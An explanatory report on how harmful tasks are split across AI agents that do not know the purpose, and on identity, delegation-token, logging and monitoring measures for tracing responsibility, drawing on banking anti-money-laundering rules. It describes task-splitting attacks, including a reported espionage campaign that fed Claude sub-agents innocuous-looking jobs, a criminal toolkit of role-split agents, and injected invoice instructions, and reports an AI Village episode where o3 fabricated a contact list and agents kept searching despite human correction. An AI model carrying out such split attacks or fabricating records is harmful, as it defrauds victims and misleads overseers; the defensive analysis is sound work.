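# Tracing responsibility when AI agents are unwitting links in a harmful task

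## How a harmful task passes through agents that do not know its purpose

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools to take actions, such as sending messages, running code or making payments. Companies already use agents to write software and process documents, and some agents pass work to other agents. When an agent takes part in a fraud or a break-in, investigators want to know who set it to work. This is hard to establish if someone has split the job so that each agent does only a part that looks harmless. These agents are unwitting intermediaries, a term for any person, company or agent that carries out part of a harmful task without knowing the task's purpose.

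### Agents, accounts and sessions

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's AI Safety Institute, describes an agent as a loop. A language model plans a step, the software around it carries out the step, and the result goes back to the model, which plans the next one. Many copies of an agent can run at once. Each has its own context, the text available to the model, and behaves as a separate agent even though the underlying model is the same. In this section, an agent "knows" only what its context contains. If the context doesn't include the task's purpose, a capable model may guess it but has little to check the guess against.

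An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Most agents depend on a provider, a company that runs a model or service and records its use by account. An account can hold any number of sessions, each a continuous exchange with a model. By default, the model has no access to other sessions, although the provider can in principle read them all.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that a victim can see what an agent did but not the account behind it. The provider can see the account and the calls to its model, but usually cannot see the agent's tools and surrounding software because they run on the customer's machines.

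Task splitting means dividing a harmful task into parts that each look harmless to whoever performs them. It works on agents partly because they accept instructions without question. Reid and colleagues note that developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind a request, so an agent that receives work from another agent tends to treat the work as sanctioned. People often pass on a job without explaining its purpose, in honest business as much as in crime; a contract translator, for example, rarely needs to know why the client wants the contract.

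### An invoice and its four handlers

Suppose a fraudster wants a furniture maker to pay its timber bill into the wrong bank account, and four agents at three companies handle parts of the task.

| Agent | Where it runs | What it sees | What the work resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent | An AI provider | A request for a profile of the furniture maker and its regular suppliers | Preparation for a sales call |
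| Drafting agent | The same AI provider, in another session | A request for an invoice and a letter about new bank details | Office work for a timber merchant |
| Mail agent | A mail service | A finished letter, an address and some routine replies | Business correspondence |
| Payment agent | A bookkeeping firm | An invoice for an expected sum and a notice of new bank details | Paying a bill |

The fraudster is the principal of the research, drafting and mail agents, whatever name the customer records show. The payment agent works for the furniture maker, so the victim's own agent makes the payment that causes the loss. A real timber merchant that had changed banks could generate much the same four pieces of work. The difference is that in the fraud the new bank account belongs to somebody else, and none of the agents has that information. The payment agent could at least expose the fraud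 by calling the merchant on a known number, while the research agent has no comparable check to make.

The companies need not have linked their systems, because the fraudster carries the pieces from one company to the next. Reid and colleagues consulted businesses in mid-2026 and found that organisations seldom connect agents to one another by design, apart from coding assistants that hand parts of a job to helper agents. They also found companies using narrowly limited agents to turn submitted documents into structured data, which is close to what the payment agent does.

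### Two older forms in finance

Banks have long dealt with structuring, the crime of splitting a payment into smaller ones to stay below a reporting threshold. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, a threshold set in 1970 that members of Congress were still pressing to raise in July 2026 (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005), a ruling by the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, FinCEN, describes two basic forms, one with deposits on several days and the other with multiple transactions at one or more branches. Small deposits prove little by themselves. *Appendix G* of the FFIEC's manual for American bank examiners gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on a Monday and $9,900 on the Wednesday, and tells banks to look into the account's history before they conclude anything.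 A provider looking at one odd request is in much the same position. But the parts of a structured payment are all money, so a bank can add them up and compare the total with the threshold. A provider can't add up a supplier profile and a letter about bank details, so somebody has to imagine what they would be used for.

The other old form is the money mule, someone who passes criminal money through their own account, knowingly or not. *Money Mules*, from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), distinguishes unwitting mules, who typically believe they are helping an employer or a romantic partner, from witting mules, who ignore warning signs, and complicit mules, who know what they are part of. The payment agent resembles the unwitting kind. According to IC3, witting mules generally start out unwitting, and some carry on after bank staff have warned them. People become suspicious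 over weeks, but an agent that begins each session afresh does not, unless someone has given it a memory, so it can be as unsuspecting at the hundredth transfer as at the first. IC3 warns that even unwitting mules may face a fine or prison, whereas threats of dismissal or liability do not deter an agent, as Reid and colleagues point out, so any pressure to take care has to fall on a person or a company. Investigators do have one advantage with agents that they lack with mules, because a provider may have kept every word of the instructions.

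### Whose records hold the parts

A split task is easier or harder to reconstruct depending on who holds the records. The simplest arrangement is one account using many sessions, like the research and drafting agents in the invoice case. The AI provider has both requests under one customer and can compare them, though it may not do so.

When a fraudster opens a separate account for each request, the provider's logs still contain all the parts of the task, but under names with no obvious connection. The provider has to work out that these accounts belong to one person before it can work out what that person is doing.

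When a task is spread across many providers, no single company has enough records to trace it. The mail service never sees the research and the AI provider never sees the payment, so each could search its own logs thoroughly and find only ordinary business. Chocron and colleagues cite a lone operator who combined Anthropic's Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compromise several Mexican government bodies. Some records may not exist, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without a provider keeping logs. Combining records takes work even when the companies are willing, as Hugging Face and OpenAI found after the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. Participants in the workshop behind the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) spoke of a growing "traceability crisis", because agents now work across tools, platforms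 and organisations while most logging is still designed for actions with an identifiable human behind them.

Real operations mix these arrangements. The invoice case has two sessions in one account and two further companies.

### Splitting in practice

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a split operation in detail. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one sequence described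 in the report, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

The attackers built a framework that broke each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning for vulnerabilities or checking credentials, and gave them to Claude sub-agents. Each job looked legitimate on its own, which is plausible because security testers do the same things for paying clients. The framework kept track of the attack, moved it from one phase to the next and combined the results of many sessions.

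Agents can be unwitting to different degrees, and an agent can see much of what is going on without knowing what it is for. According to Anthropic, Claude kept its working context over several days and wrote files listing harvested credentials, extracted data and the progress of the attack. An agent that writes such files knows much of what is happening, but Claude seems not to have known the truth about who had asked for the work and whether the targets had agreed to it.

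The sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the operation. Anthropic spent ten days mapping it and banned accounts as it identified them, so the group had used several accounts as well as many sessions. Anthropic's records cover only Claude, so it could not tell from them whether the group also used other companies' models.

In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the threat-intelligence group of the network company Cisco, studied the practice through a large number of logs from the machines of criminals and other hackers. Coding agents leave these logs of their prompts on the computers that run them, and the hackers had accidentally exposed them online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Some of the hackers had spread risky work over several sessions and files. The makers of one toolkit, Hephaestus, defined more than a dozen agents with separate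 roles, including a scout, a navigator and specialists for particular environments, along with 15 numbered playbooks for separate stages. None of the agents had the full objective. The toolkit's operators ran campaigns over several months and compromised a series of victims, mainly in Southeast Asia.

Many other operators in the collection did none of this. The operator of a bulk-mail scheme stated the objective openly. A Turkish-speaking operator of a cryptocurrency-mining scheme got only as far as asking whether one AI could direct others on three servers, and Talos found no evidence that this ever worked. Because the logs come from people careless enough to leave them in the open, they are a poor guide to how often operators split tasks, but they are good evidence that some do. Research from 2024 onward supports this, including *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones,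 Dragan and Steinhardt, 2025), which found that people can misuse models in combination even when each model is safe by itself.

### Where the harm comes together

In the espionage campaign, the attackers combined the results in their own framework, which no provider could inspect. Providers also cannot see the fraudster put the supplier profile together with the letter. When harm is assembled outside the systems a defender controls, the defender has to infer the whole task from whatever fragments passed through those systems.

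Other harm leaves evidence that the defender can inspect. The new bank details are in the furniture maker's supplier ledger, where a bookkeeper can compare them with the old ones without knowing that an agent took part. One operation can involve both kinds of harm. Anthropic's example of a database theft includes creating a backdoor, a user account on the victim's own system that the victim's staff could find. The weakness of inspection is that the money may be gone by the time anyone reads the ledger.

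False information can spread through shared files without anyone intending harm. Reid and colleagues describe an episode from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 told a Claude model to look up the list, the Claude model created an empty file with a matching name. Every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. The four agents working on the project, including o3 and the Claude model, spent four days searching for the list, although humans repeatedly told them there was none. The file could be inspected throughout. A note of who had created it, and on what evidence, would have marked it as a fabrication without anyone having to reconstruct the conversation.

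### What happened, what caused it, and who must answer

When the furniture maker discovers its loss, it will probably ask who did this. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a design for recording what agents do, argues that this question combines three others with different standards of evidence: what happened, what caused it, and who must answer for it.

The bookkeeping firm can see from its log that the payment agent accepted new bank details and paid, but it can trace the payment back only as far as a letter. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a log records one agent's call to an outside service but omits the agent that delegated the task, so investigators can identify the agent that made the call but nobody behind it.

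Even a complete record might leave the cause in doubt. A common test is whether an act was a but-for cause, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it. The payment agent's transfer meets this test. The mail agent's work may not, because the fraudster could have used another mail agent. If three mail agents each send the letter, it still arrives when any one of them is removed. None of the three is then a but-for cause, even though the letter would not have arrived if all three had been removed. Sardianos and colleagues use the term attribution laundering for deliberately spreading an act over interchangeable agents so that no single one is a but-for cause. The same problem can arise without anyone intending it. Reid and colleagues describe harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions, and conclude that investigators can attribute it only to the participating agents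 as a group.

Attribution establishes which agent, account or principal an action came from. Accountability means establishing who must answer for a harm, which takes more than attribution. The payment agent is the most obvious cause of the loss, but it has no money to repay it. The bookkeeping firm behind it followed the routine of its client, who is the victim. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a way for outsiders to verify that an agent acts for a specific human and has that human's permission. That could help to name a principal, but the fraudster can give the mail agent valid permission to send a letter. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations assign accountability in advance to system owners or to whoever approves an action, so that it does not depend entirely on finding one decisive actor afterwards.

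Views on how to establish responsibility fall into five groups, which differ largely in which of these questions they put first. The first group wants providers to verify their customers' identities and tie every agent to a responsible person, as banks do under "know your customer" rules. The second trusts conduct more than identity documents and wants providers to monitor accounts over time, as banks monitor transactions for signs of money laundering. The third, drawing on computer forensics, proposes recording events as a network of influences so that investigators can reconstruct the chain after the harm. The fourth expects that in many cases investigators won't be able to reconstruct the chain, and wants the law to assign responsibility anyway. The fifth opposes extending the banking model to AI at all.

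## View one: verify the customer and tie every agent to a responsible person

People who favour identity checks want every agent to be traceable to somebody whom a court can fine, imprison or order to pay, because punishment can't deter an agent and an agent can't compensate a victim. Andres Knobel, who studies company ownership for the campaign group Tax Justice Network, makes this argument in ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025). Knobel warns that an agent could set up and run hundreds of limited-liability companies by itself, and that no penalty would deter it. He wants the law to require at least one human in every company. Officials would check that this person exists when the company is founded and again whenever it changes hands, because otherwise an agent could buy a ready-made company. The human would be liable even if their only contribution was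 a vague prompt such as "create a business to make money".

Knobel calls the article exploratory, and companies without humans are still largely hypothetical, but the reasoning applies equally to the fraudster's mail agent. Participants in the Institute for Security and Technology workshop wanted agents to have "responsibility anchors", identity markers and records of custody that stay with an agent as it moves between systems.

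Identity checks work even if nobody can see what a task is for, which is an advantage when the task is split. In the invoice case, the AI provider could know who asked for the furniture maker's profile without knowing why. If the fraudster had used a separate account for the letter, the provider could also tell from the verified names that both accounts had the same owner.

### What a bank has to find out

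"Know your customer" (KYC) is the duty to verify who a customer is and what risk they pose. FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* lists four core requirements for American banks: verify the customer's identity, verify the beneficial owners of any company that opens an account, learn enough about the purpose of the relationship to draw up a risk profile, and watch for suspicious transactions while keeping the customer's details up to date. A beneficial owner is the human being who ultimately owns or controls a company or account. The bank must identify everyone who owns 25 percent or more of the company, and also an individual who controls it.

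Until February 2026, banks had to repeat the ownership check each time a company opened another account. FinCEN then relaxed the rule. According to the law firm Orrick's *FinCEN grants ‘exceptive relief’ from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026), a bank must now check ownership when the company opens its first account, when new facts cast doubt on what the bank was told, and when the bank's own risk procedures require it.

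The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), which applies from July 2027, also sets the threshold at 25 percent and explains how to calculate indirect ownership. The bank multiplies the shares along each chain of companies and adds the results. Suppose a woman owns half of a company that holds 40 percent of the customer, and 30 percent of another company that holds 20 percent. Her indirect stakes are 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 percent and 0.3 × 0.2 = 6 percent, which total 26 percent. She is therefore a beneficial owner, although neither stake alone would make her one. Control can also make someone a beneficial owner when their indirect stake is below the threshold. Someone with 60 percent of a company that holds 30 percent of the customer has an indirect stake of only 18 percent, but is a beneficial owner because they control a company whose own holding meets the threshold. The European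 Commission may lower the threshold for riskier kinds of company, normally to 15 percent or less.

Nobody owns shares in an agent's task, so ownership percentages don't apply directly to AI. The European rules on control fit better. They cover informal agreements, family ties and nominee arrangements, in which one person acts on another's instructions. An agent's principal is much like the person who instructs a nominee.

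The risk profile determines how closely the bank looks at a customer's transactions. According to the European Parliament's *Prevention of the use of the financial system* (2024), European rules require a bank to examine where money comes from, where it is going and why if a transaction is complex, unusually large, unusual in its pattern or without an obvious lawful purpose. How often a bank must update a customer's information also depends on risk under European Union rules.

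An AI provider could copy all of this and still learn little about the invoice fraud in advance. A fraudster who signs up as a sales consultant would probably get a low-risk profile, and a request for supplier research would fit that profile. The checks would be more useful after the loss, when investigators are trying to identify the person behind the account.

### Information that travels with the money

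Banks must also pass on some customer and payment details when they transfer money. The US Travel Rule, which FinCEN's *Funds “Travel” Regulations* (2010) explains, applies to transfers of $3,000 or more. The sender's bank must include the sender's name, address and account number in the payment order, along with the amount, the date and the names of the sending and receiving institutions. It may not use a code name for the sender. An intermediary bank must pass on what it receives but has no general duty to retrieve missing details. The Treasury introduced the rule because incomplete or slow records had held up criminal investigations.

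Names can also get lost when a business bundles transfers. If five customers of a money transmitter send funds to five people, the bank that moves the combined sum may list only the sending and receiving transmitters. The sending transmitter then has to get the five names to the receiving one some other way.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money laundering standards, revised the international version of the rule in June 2025. The payment chain now begins with the institution that takes the customer's instruction, so investigators know where to get the original information (FATF, 2025). For cross-border payments above 1,000 dollars or euros between individuals, the message will have to include a name, address and date of birth. The changes take effect by the end of 2030, and FATF was still consulting on guidance in June 2026, according to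 A&O Shearman's *FATF consults on guidance to increase payment transparency* (2026).

The part of FATF's revision most useful to the furniture maker will require institutions to use tools that guard against fraud and error, such as checks on the recipient's bank details. A bank that compared the timber merchant's name with the account number on the invoice could stop the payment without knowing anything about the agents.

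### From computing power to individual agents

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, was the first detailed proposal to bring KYC into AI. It proposed that the US government make cloud companies verify customers who use enough computing power to develop the most advanced models. The companies would also keep records and report high-risk customers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a related rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting duty came from a 2023 executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. The identity checks rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021,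 which the revocation did not affect.

A scheme of this kind would miss the invoice fraud, since writing a letter takes almost no computing power. Alan Chan and colleagues focused instead on the running system. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), they proposed an identifier for each instance of an AI system, down to a single chat session. Anyone dealing with the instance could use the identifier to look up information such as its safety certifications, and an investigator could find out whom to contact about an incident. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), also led by Chan, places identifiers among a wider set of shared systems outside the agents, including tools to detect and remedy harmful actions.

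An identifier for an agent doesn't show what its principal has allowed it to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, by Tobin South and colleagues, addresses this with tokens, pieces of signed data that a service checks before it grants access. One token identifies the user and another identifies the agent. A third, the delegation token, links the two and states the agent's permissions. The design extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another.

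### A delegation chain for the timber invoice

A delegation chain is the sequence of authorisations from a principal to an agent and on to further agents. Suppose the furniture maker authorises the bookkeeping firm's payment agent to pay the furniture maker's suppliers. The payment agent passes the timber invoice to the firm's reading agent to extract the sum and the bank details. The scan is poor, so the reading agent hires an outside text-recognition service.

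| Step | Who issues the credential | Whom it names | What it permits | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The furniture maker authorises the payment agent | The bookkeeping firm's login server | The furniture maker and the payment agent | Reading invoices and paying suppliers up to $8,000 each | After a month |
| The payment agent passes on the invoice | The same server | The furniture maker and the reading agent, acting for the payment agent | Reading one invoice | After ten minutes |
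| The reading agent hires the outside service | The outside service | The bookkeeping firm | Anything in the firm's subscription | When somebody cancels the key |

To get its credential, the payment agent sends the server its own proof of identity and the furniture maker's token. The server replies with a new token that has separate fields for the user and the agent. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and products, contrasts this with impersonation, in which the agent reuses the customer's token. With impersonation, the bank's log would show that the furniture maker had paid, with no trace of an agent.

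The reading agent goes through the same exchange. Its token can include the payment agent's name inside the reading agent's entry, so a single token can record a short chain. Under RFC 8693, the internet standard for these exchanges, the earlier names are for information only, and a service must base its decision on the user, the permissions and the current agent.

Permissions should shrink at every step, which engineers call scope attenuation. The reading agent has no authority to pay anyone, so an instruction hidden in the invoice can't make it send money. It could still be tricked into giving the payment agent the wrong account number.

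In this example, the wording of the permission to pay matters more than anyone's identity. It covers suppliers but doesn't mention account numbers, so the fraudulent payment falls within the payment agent's authority and every signature is valid. If the permission had listed the timber merchant's existing account, the new bank details would have fallen outside it and the agent would have had to ask for approval. A protocol called CIBA can send that request to the customer's phone when nobody is logged in, though a busy owner who has just read a convincing letter might approve it anyway.

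The chain breaks at the outside service. Otsuka and colleagues explain that a company receiving a token from another organisation usually has no reason to trust the server that issued it. The two companies may describe permissions in different terms, and the recipient can't check whether the earlier steps were legitimate. The text-recognition service therefore relies on an ordinary account key in the bookkeeping firm's name. An investigator who starts with the service's logs can trace the task to the bookkeeping firm but needs the firm's own records to go further. If the service sends the scan on to a third company, that company sees only the service, much as a bank sees only the money transmitter when payments arrive in a bundle.

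Under the European Union regulation, a bank may rely on customer checks that another regulated firm has carried out, but it remains responsible for the result. The two firms need a written agreement, and the other firm must supply copies of its evidence within five working days of a request. When an agent picks a service in the middle of a task, no such agreement is in place.

Some payment systems also do away with the account. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the security of agents that trade and pay, describes x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase started. A service replies to an agent's request with a price, and the agent pays and repeats the request. The two sides need no prior billing relationship, so the service may have no customer to verify.

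The gap on the fraudster's side of the invoice case is simpler. The fraudster carries the letter from the AI provider to the mail service by hand, so no token connects the two companies. Each company could have a valid credential that traces back to the fraudster. The furniture maker's lawyers could use the letter to ask the mail service for a name, although a verified name may belong to someone who has lent or sold it. They would have no reason to approach the AI provider unless something in the letter pointed to it.

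### What agent protocols record

Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 sources up to April 2026 and found no standard that covered an agent's identity from registration to its last action. OAuth 2.0 handles a single delegation well but has no established way to handle several in a row. They conclude that no deployed protocol can prove cryptographically which person authorised which agent to take a particular action at the third or fourth step.

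The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, deliberately does not cover identity. Since January 2026 it has supported a stricter version of OAuth for connections over the web, so a server can check an agent's token when the agent connects. After that, the agent can use every tool on the server, and a tool call does not refer to the consent that justified it.

Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents find and contact each other through an Agent Card, a file that lists an agent's name, address and skills. The operator writes the card and can sign it to protect it against tampering, but no outside body confirms its contents. The fraudster could publish a properly signed card for the accounts department of a timber merchant.

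AIMS, a more ambitious draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, would bind each agent to a human or organisational owner. It would also tie the agent's tokens to a secret key so that a thief could not use a copied token. In April, the draft's security considerations section still read "TODO Security".

Many companies don't use what already exists. In a 2026 industry survey cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9 percent of organisations treated agents as independent identities, and 45.6 percent ran them on shared keys. A log entry made with a shared key shows which organisation acted, but may not show which of its agents did.

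Payment protocols tend to record more about consent, because customers dispute charges. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed mandates that set out what the user has approved, such as a spending limit or an exact basket of goods. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) illustrates the need with an agent told to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys the shirt. Its general permission to use the shop, perhaps granted weeks earlier, is still valid at the checkout, but the instruction not to buy never leaves the agent's provider. AP2 could help by showing the retailer and the payment service the approved limits. It does not settle who bears the loss or how long companies must keep the evidence.

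According to Mao and colleagues, AP2 had no widely adopted reference implementation in early 2026. They considered the Machine Payments Protocol, from the payments company Stripe and the blockchain Tempo, the most mature system they studied because it was already handling live payments. A mandate would help the furniture maker settle a dispute with the bookkeeping firm over whether the agent was allowed to pay, but it would contain no information about who wrote the invoice.

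### NIST and the AI AGENT Act

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper on how agents could prove their authority and connect it to a person. Luitel reported in August that NIST was reviewing the comments. NIST's first project covers agents that work inside an organisation and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. In the invoice case, the project would cover the bookkeeping firm's two agents but not anything the fraudster sends.

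Singapore's Cyber Security Agency had gone further in October 2025. According to Otsuka and colleagues, its guidance tells organisations to keep a registry of trusted agents and prohibits agents from passing privileges to each other without explicit authorisation.

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on 21 July 2026, the same day OpenAI reported its agents' part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The bill's main purpose is to open large online platforms to the agents consumers choose. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft released in June, covers platforms with more than 50 million American customers. Companies that provide agents would register with the Federal Trade Commission, which could let them vouch for themselves at first. Their agents would have to keep real-time records of what they do for each user.

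The draft also covers the step where the invoice chain breaks. An agent could hand a user's authority to another company's agent only with the user's express, specific and revocable permission, and the new agent would take on the same duties. NIST would have 180 days to identify or write technical standards for delegation credentials that are limited in scope and easy to revoke. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* pointed out that the prerequisites for such a system were not yet in place.

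The draft's design is awkward for tracing a fraudster. It requires companies that supply agents to register, but not their users, unless they run their own agents. Its duties protect users from agents, but in the invoice case the mail agent's user is the fraudster. The draft also makes an exception for records that a user has told the agent to delete. A platform could shut out an agent that repeatedly facilitates fraud, but that would be too late to help the furniture maker.

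The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) found further gaps in Warner's bill. The bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an agent with valid credentials does something unauthorised. It also leaves out agents that operate a user's browser and appear to the platform as the user. Luitel adds that the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence from one company's systems to the next. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and will lapse if Congress hasn't passed it by the end of the session in early January 2027. Some senators want to go straight to liability. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Josh Hawley used a hearing on 30 September to pitch a bill that would make technology companies liable for attacks by agents.

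### Anonymous use and checks that rise with risk

If every agent must be traceable to a verified person, nobody can use one anonymously. Someone who wants help with a debt, an illness or a complaint against an employer may have good reason not to hand over a passport first. Otsuka and colleagues also describe a security problem. When a company blocks agents that lack approved credentials, employees with honest uses for them move to channels that nobody logs. Hobbyists and small organisations may fail the checks because they can't afford the paperwork, even if they are trustworthy.

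Supporters of verification reply that checks can be stricter for riskier services. Banking already works this way. Under the European rules, customer checks on a one-off transaction generally begin at €10,000, with lower thresholds of €3,000 for cash and €1,000 for cryptocurrency firms. Chan and colleagues thought identifiers were most warranted where an AI system could have a large effect on the world, for example by making payments or contacting real people. An AI provider could answer questions and draft letters for anyone, but require proof of identity before an agent moves money or scans someone else's network.

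Cryptography could make the remaining checks less intrusive. With a zero-knowledge proof, a customer can show that they hold a valid credential without revealing the information in it. Investigators would then need a way to get the customer's name from the credential's issuer, or the proof would be useless for tracing. Otsuka and colleagues warn that the pattern of checks can also reveal information, because each check records when an agent sought access and to what.

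Task splitting makes it harder to set the levels. The fraudster could get the supplier profile and the letter from services that ask for no identification, much as someone can split a large deposit into smaller ones to stay below the reporting threshold. This may not matter much in the invoice case, because the letter still has to reach the furniture maker and the money has to arrive in a bank account that somebody opened. But an attacker who needs only information can collect the parts from low-risk services and combine them on a private computer, without using a service that asks for a name.

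## View two: watch accounts over time, as banks watch transactions

A verified name shows who opened an account but little about what the account is for, so people who favour monitoring would rather study what the account does. If every request in a split task looks harmless, a provider gains little by examining each one more closely. It has to examine the whole account, or a group of related accounts, over weeks or months. A timber merchant that changes its bank sends out one new set of bank details. An account that writes such letters for twelve different suppliers in a month, all with the same bank account number, is very unlikely to belong to any of them. It might belong to a firm that collects their debts, but somebody should check, and they would have no reason to if they saw only one letter.

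Banks have the same difficulty with payments. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2023), a review of the methods banks use, notes that it can be hard to tell from a single transaction whether it is money laundering. Its remedy is to analyze the account or customer instead.

Monitoring also works against people who hide behind someone else's name. A fraudster who rents a verified account still has to use it for the fraud. Anthropic discovered the 2025 espionage campaign through the accounts' sustained activity.

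### From a cash deposit to a report

Anti-money laundering (AML) monitoring begins with adding up a customer's transactions. In the United States, a customer can't avoid the $10,000 cash report by visiting several branches on the same day. According to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a bank must treat cash transactions across all its domestic branches as a single transaction if it knows they are by or for the same person and either the cash paid in or the cash taken out exceeds $10,000 in one business day. Weekend deposits count towards the next business day, so $4,000 on Saturday, $4,000 on Sunday and $3,000 on Monday make a reportable $11,000. The deposits can be in different accounts. FinCEN gives the example of someone who deposits $5,000 in a personal account and, later the same day, $6,000 in an employer's account.

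This defeats simple structuring but misses a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday. For such cases banks write scenario rules, which Jensen and Iosifidis describe as "if-this-then-that" statements. A rule might raise an alert when an account receives three cash deposits between $8,000 and $10,000 within ten days, but it would also flag a shopkeeper whose takings happen to fall in that range. The shopkeeper has done nothing wrong, because the American ban in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) covers only people who act for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements. Structuring resembles task splitting in that dividing up a deposit or a piece of work is ordinary behaviour, and only the reason for doing it can make it an offence.

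Banks can reduce this problem by comparing customers with their peers. In one project that Jensen and Iosifidis review, researchers used about 8.2 million transactions to sort customers into clusters, then scored each new transaction by how its size and frequency compared with the customer's own cluster. A $9,500 deposit that is routine for a busy restaurant would be odd for a student. The researchers had no confirmed cases to test against, so they could not say how well the method worked. Banks can also compare a customer's activity with that customer's own history. In September 2026 the US Treasury was considering whether its rules should account for how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

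Statistical systems combine such comparisons into a single number. Let *x* stand for the recorded facts about a transaction, an account or a customer, and *F(x)* for the estimated probability that the bank should report it. The system raises an alert when *F(x)* ≥ *ε*, where *ε* is a threshold the bank chooses. With a lower threshold, the bank catches more launderers but its staff also have to investigate more innocent customers.

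A bank officer then reviews the alert and dismisses it or reports it. Reviews also start when staff notice something odd at the counter, a route FFIEC lists alongside automated systems. The report goes to a national financial intelligence unit. In the United States, the report is called a suspicious activity report and the unit is FinCEN. The report contains the transactions, information about the customer and a written account of why the transactions look suspicious (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2025, *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems*). The bank is reporting a suspicion and doesn't have to prove a crime.

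Over 98 percent of the alerts from traditional rules can be false. Banks also hear little about what becomes of their reports, so they have few confirmed cases to help them improve the rules. In a proposed rule quoted in JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*, FinCEN accepts that a bank can't detect and report every potentially illicit transaction.

### Payments drawn as a network

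Launderers often spread money over several accounts, so that the history of any one of them looks unremarkable. Analysts therefore draw the accounts as points, called nodes, and each payment as an arrow between two nodes with an amount and a time attached. Two accounts can have many arrows between them. Certain shapes in the resulting graph are common in laundering, and Altman, Blanuša and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models*, define them precisely:

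- In a fan-out, one account pays at least two others.
- In a fan-in, at least two accounts pay the same one.
- In a scatter-gather, one account fans money out to a set of intermediaries, and the same intermediaries fan it in to another account.
- In a cycle, the money returns to the account it started from, and passes through every other account on the way no more than once.

In the paper's example of a cycle, account A sends $1,400 to account C in May, C sends 1,200 Swiss francs to account D in June, and D sends $1,100 back to A in July. The three payments differ in amount, currency and method, and none of them alone suggests that A is paying itself.

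All these shapes also occur in honest business. Suppose a launderer moves $36,000 through four intermediaries, who each keep a $200 fee. In the same week, a builder pays four subcontractors, who all buy their wood from the same timber merchant.

| Middle account | Launderer pays it | It pays the destination | Builder pays it | It pays the timber merchant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9,000 on Monday | $8,800 on Tuesday | $9,000 on Monday | $2,100 after 9 days |
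| 2 | $9,000 on Monday | $8,800 on Wednesday | $9,000 on Monday | $3,400 after 3 days |
| 3 | $9,000 on Tuesday | $8,800 on Wednesday | $9,000 on Tuesday | $900 after 16 days |
| 4 | $9,000 on Tuesday | $8,800 on Thursday | $9,000 on Tuesday | $4,600 after 6 days |
| Total | $36,000 | $35,200 | $36,000 | $11,000 |

A rule that flags transfers above $10,000 catches neither the launderer nor the builder. A rule that flags weekly outgoing payments totaling more than $30,000 catches the launderer but also the builder, since each has paid out $36,000.

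A graph search for scatter-gather also finds both cases, because the arrows have the same shape. The analyst can then separate them by amount and timing, for instance by requiring each middle account to pass on at least 90 percent of what it received within three days. The launderer's intermediaries meet this condition, passing on 98 percent within two days, but no subcontractor does, since none spends more than 51 percent on wood. A launderer could still avoid detection by leaving the money in the middle accounts for a month.

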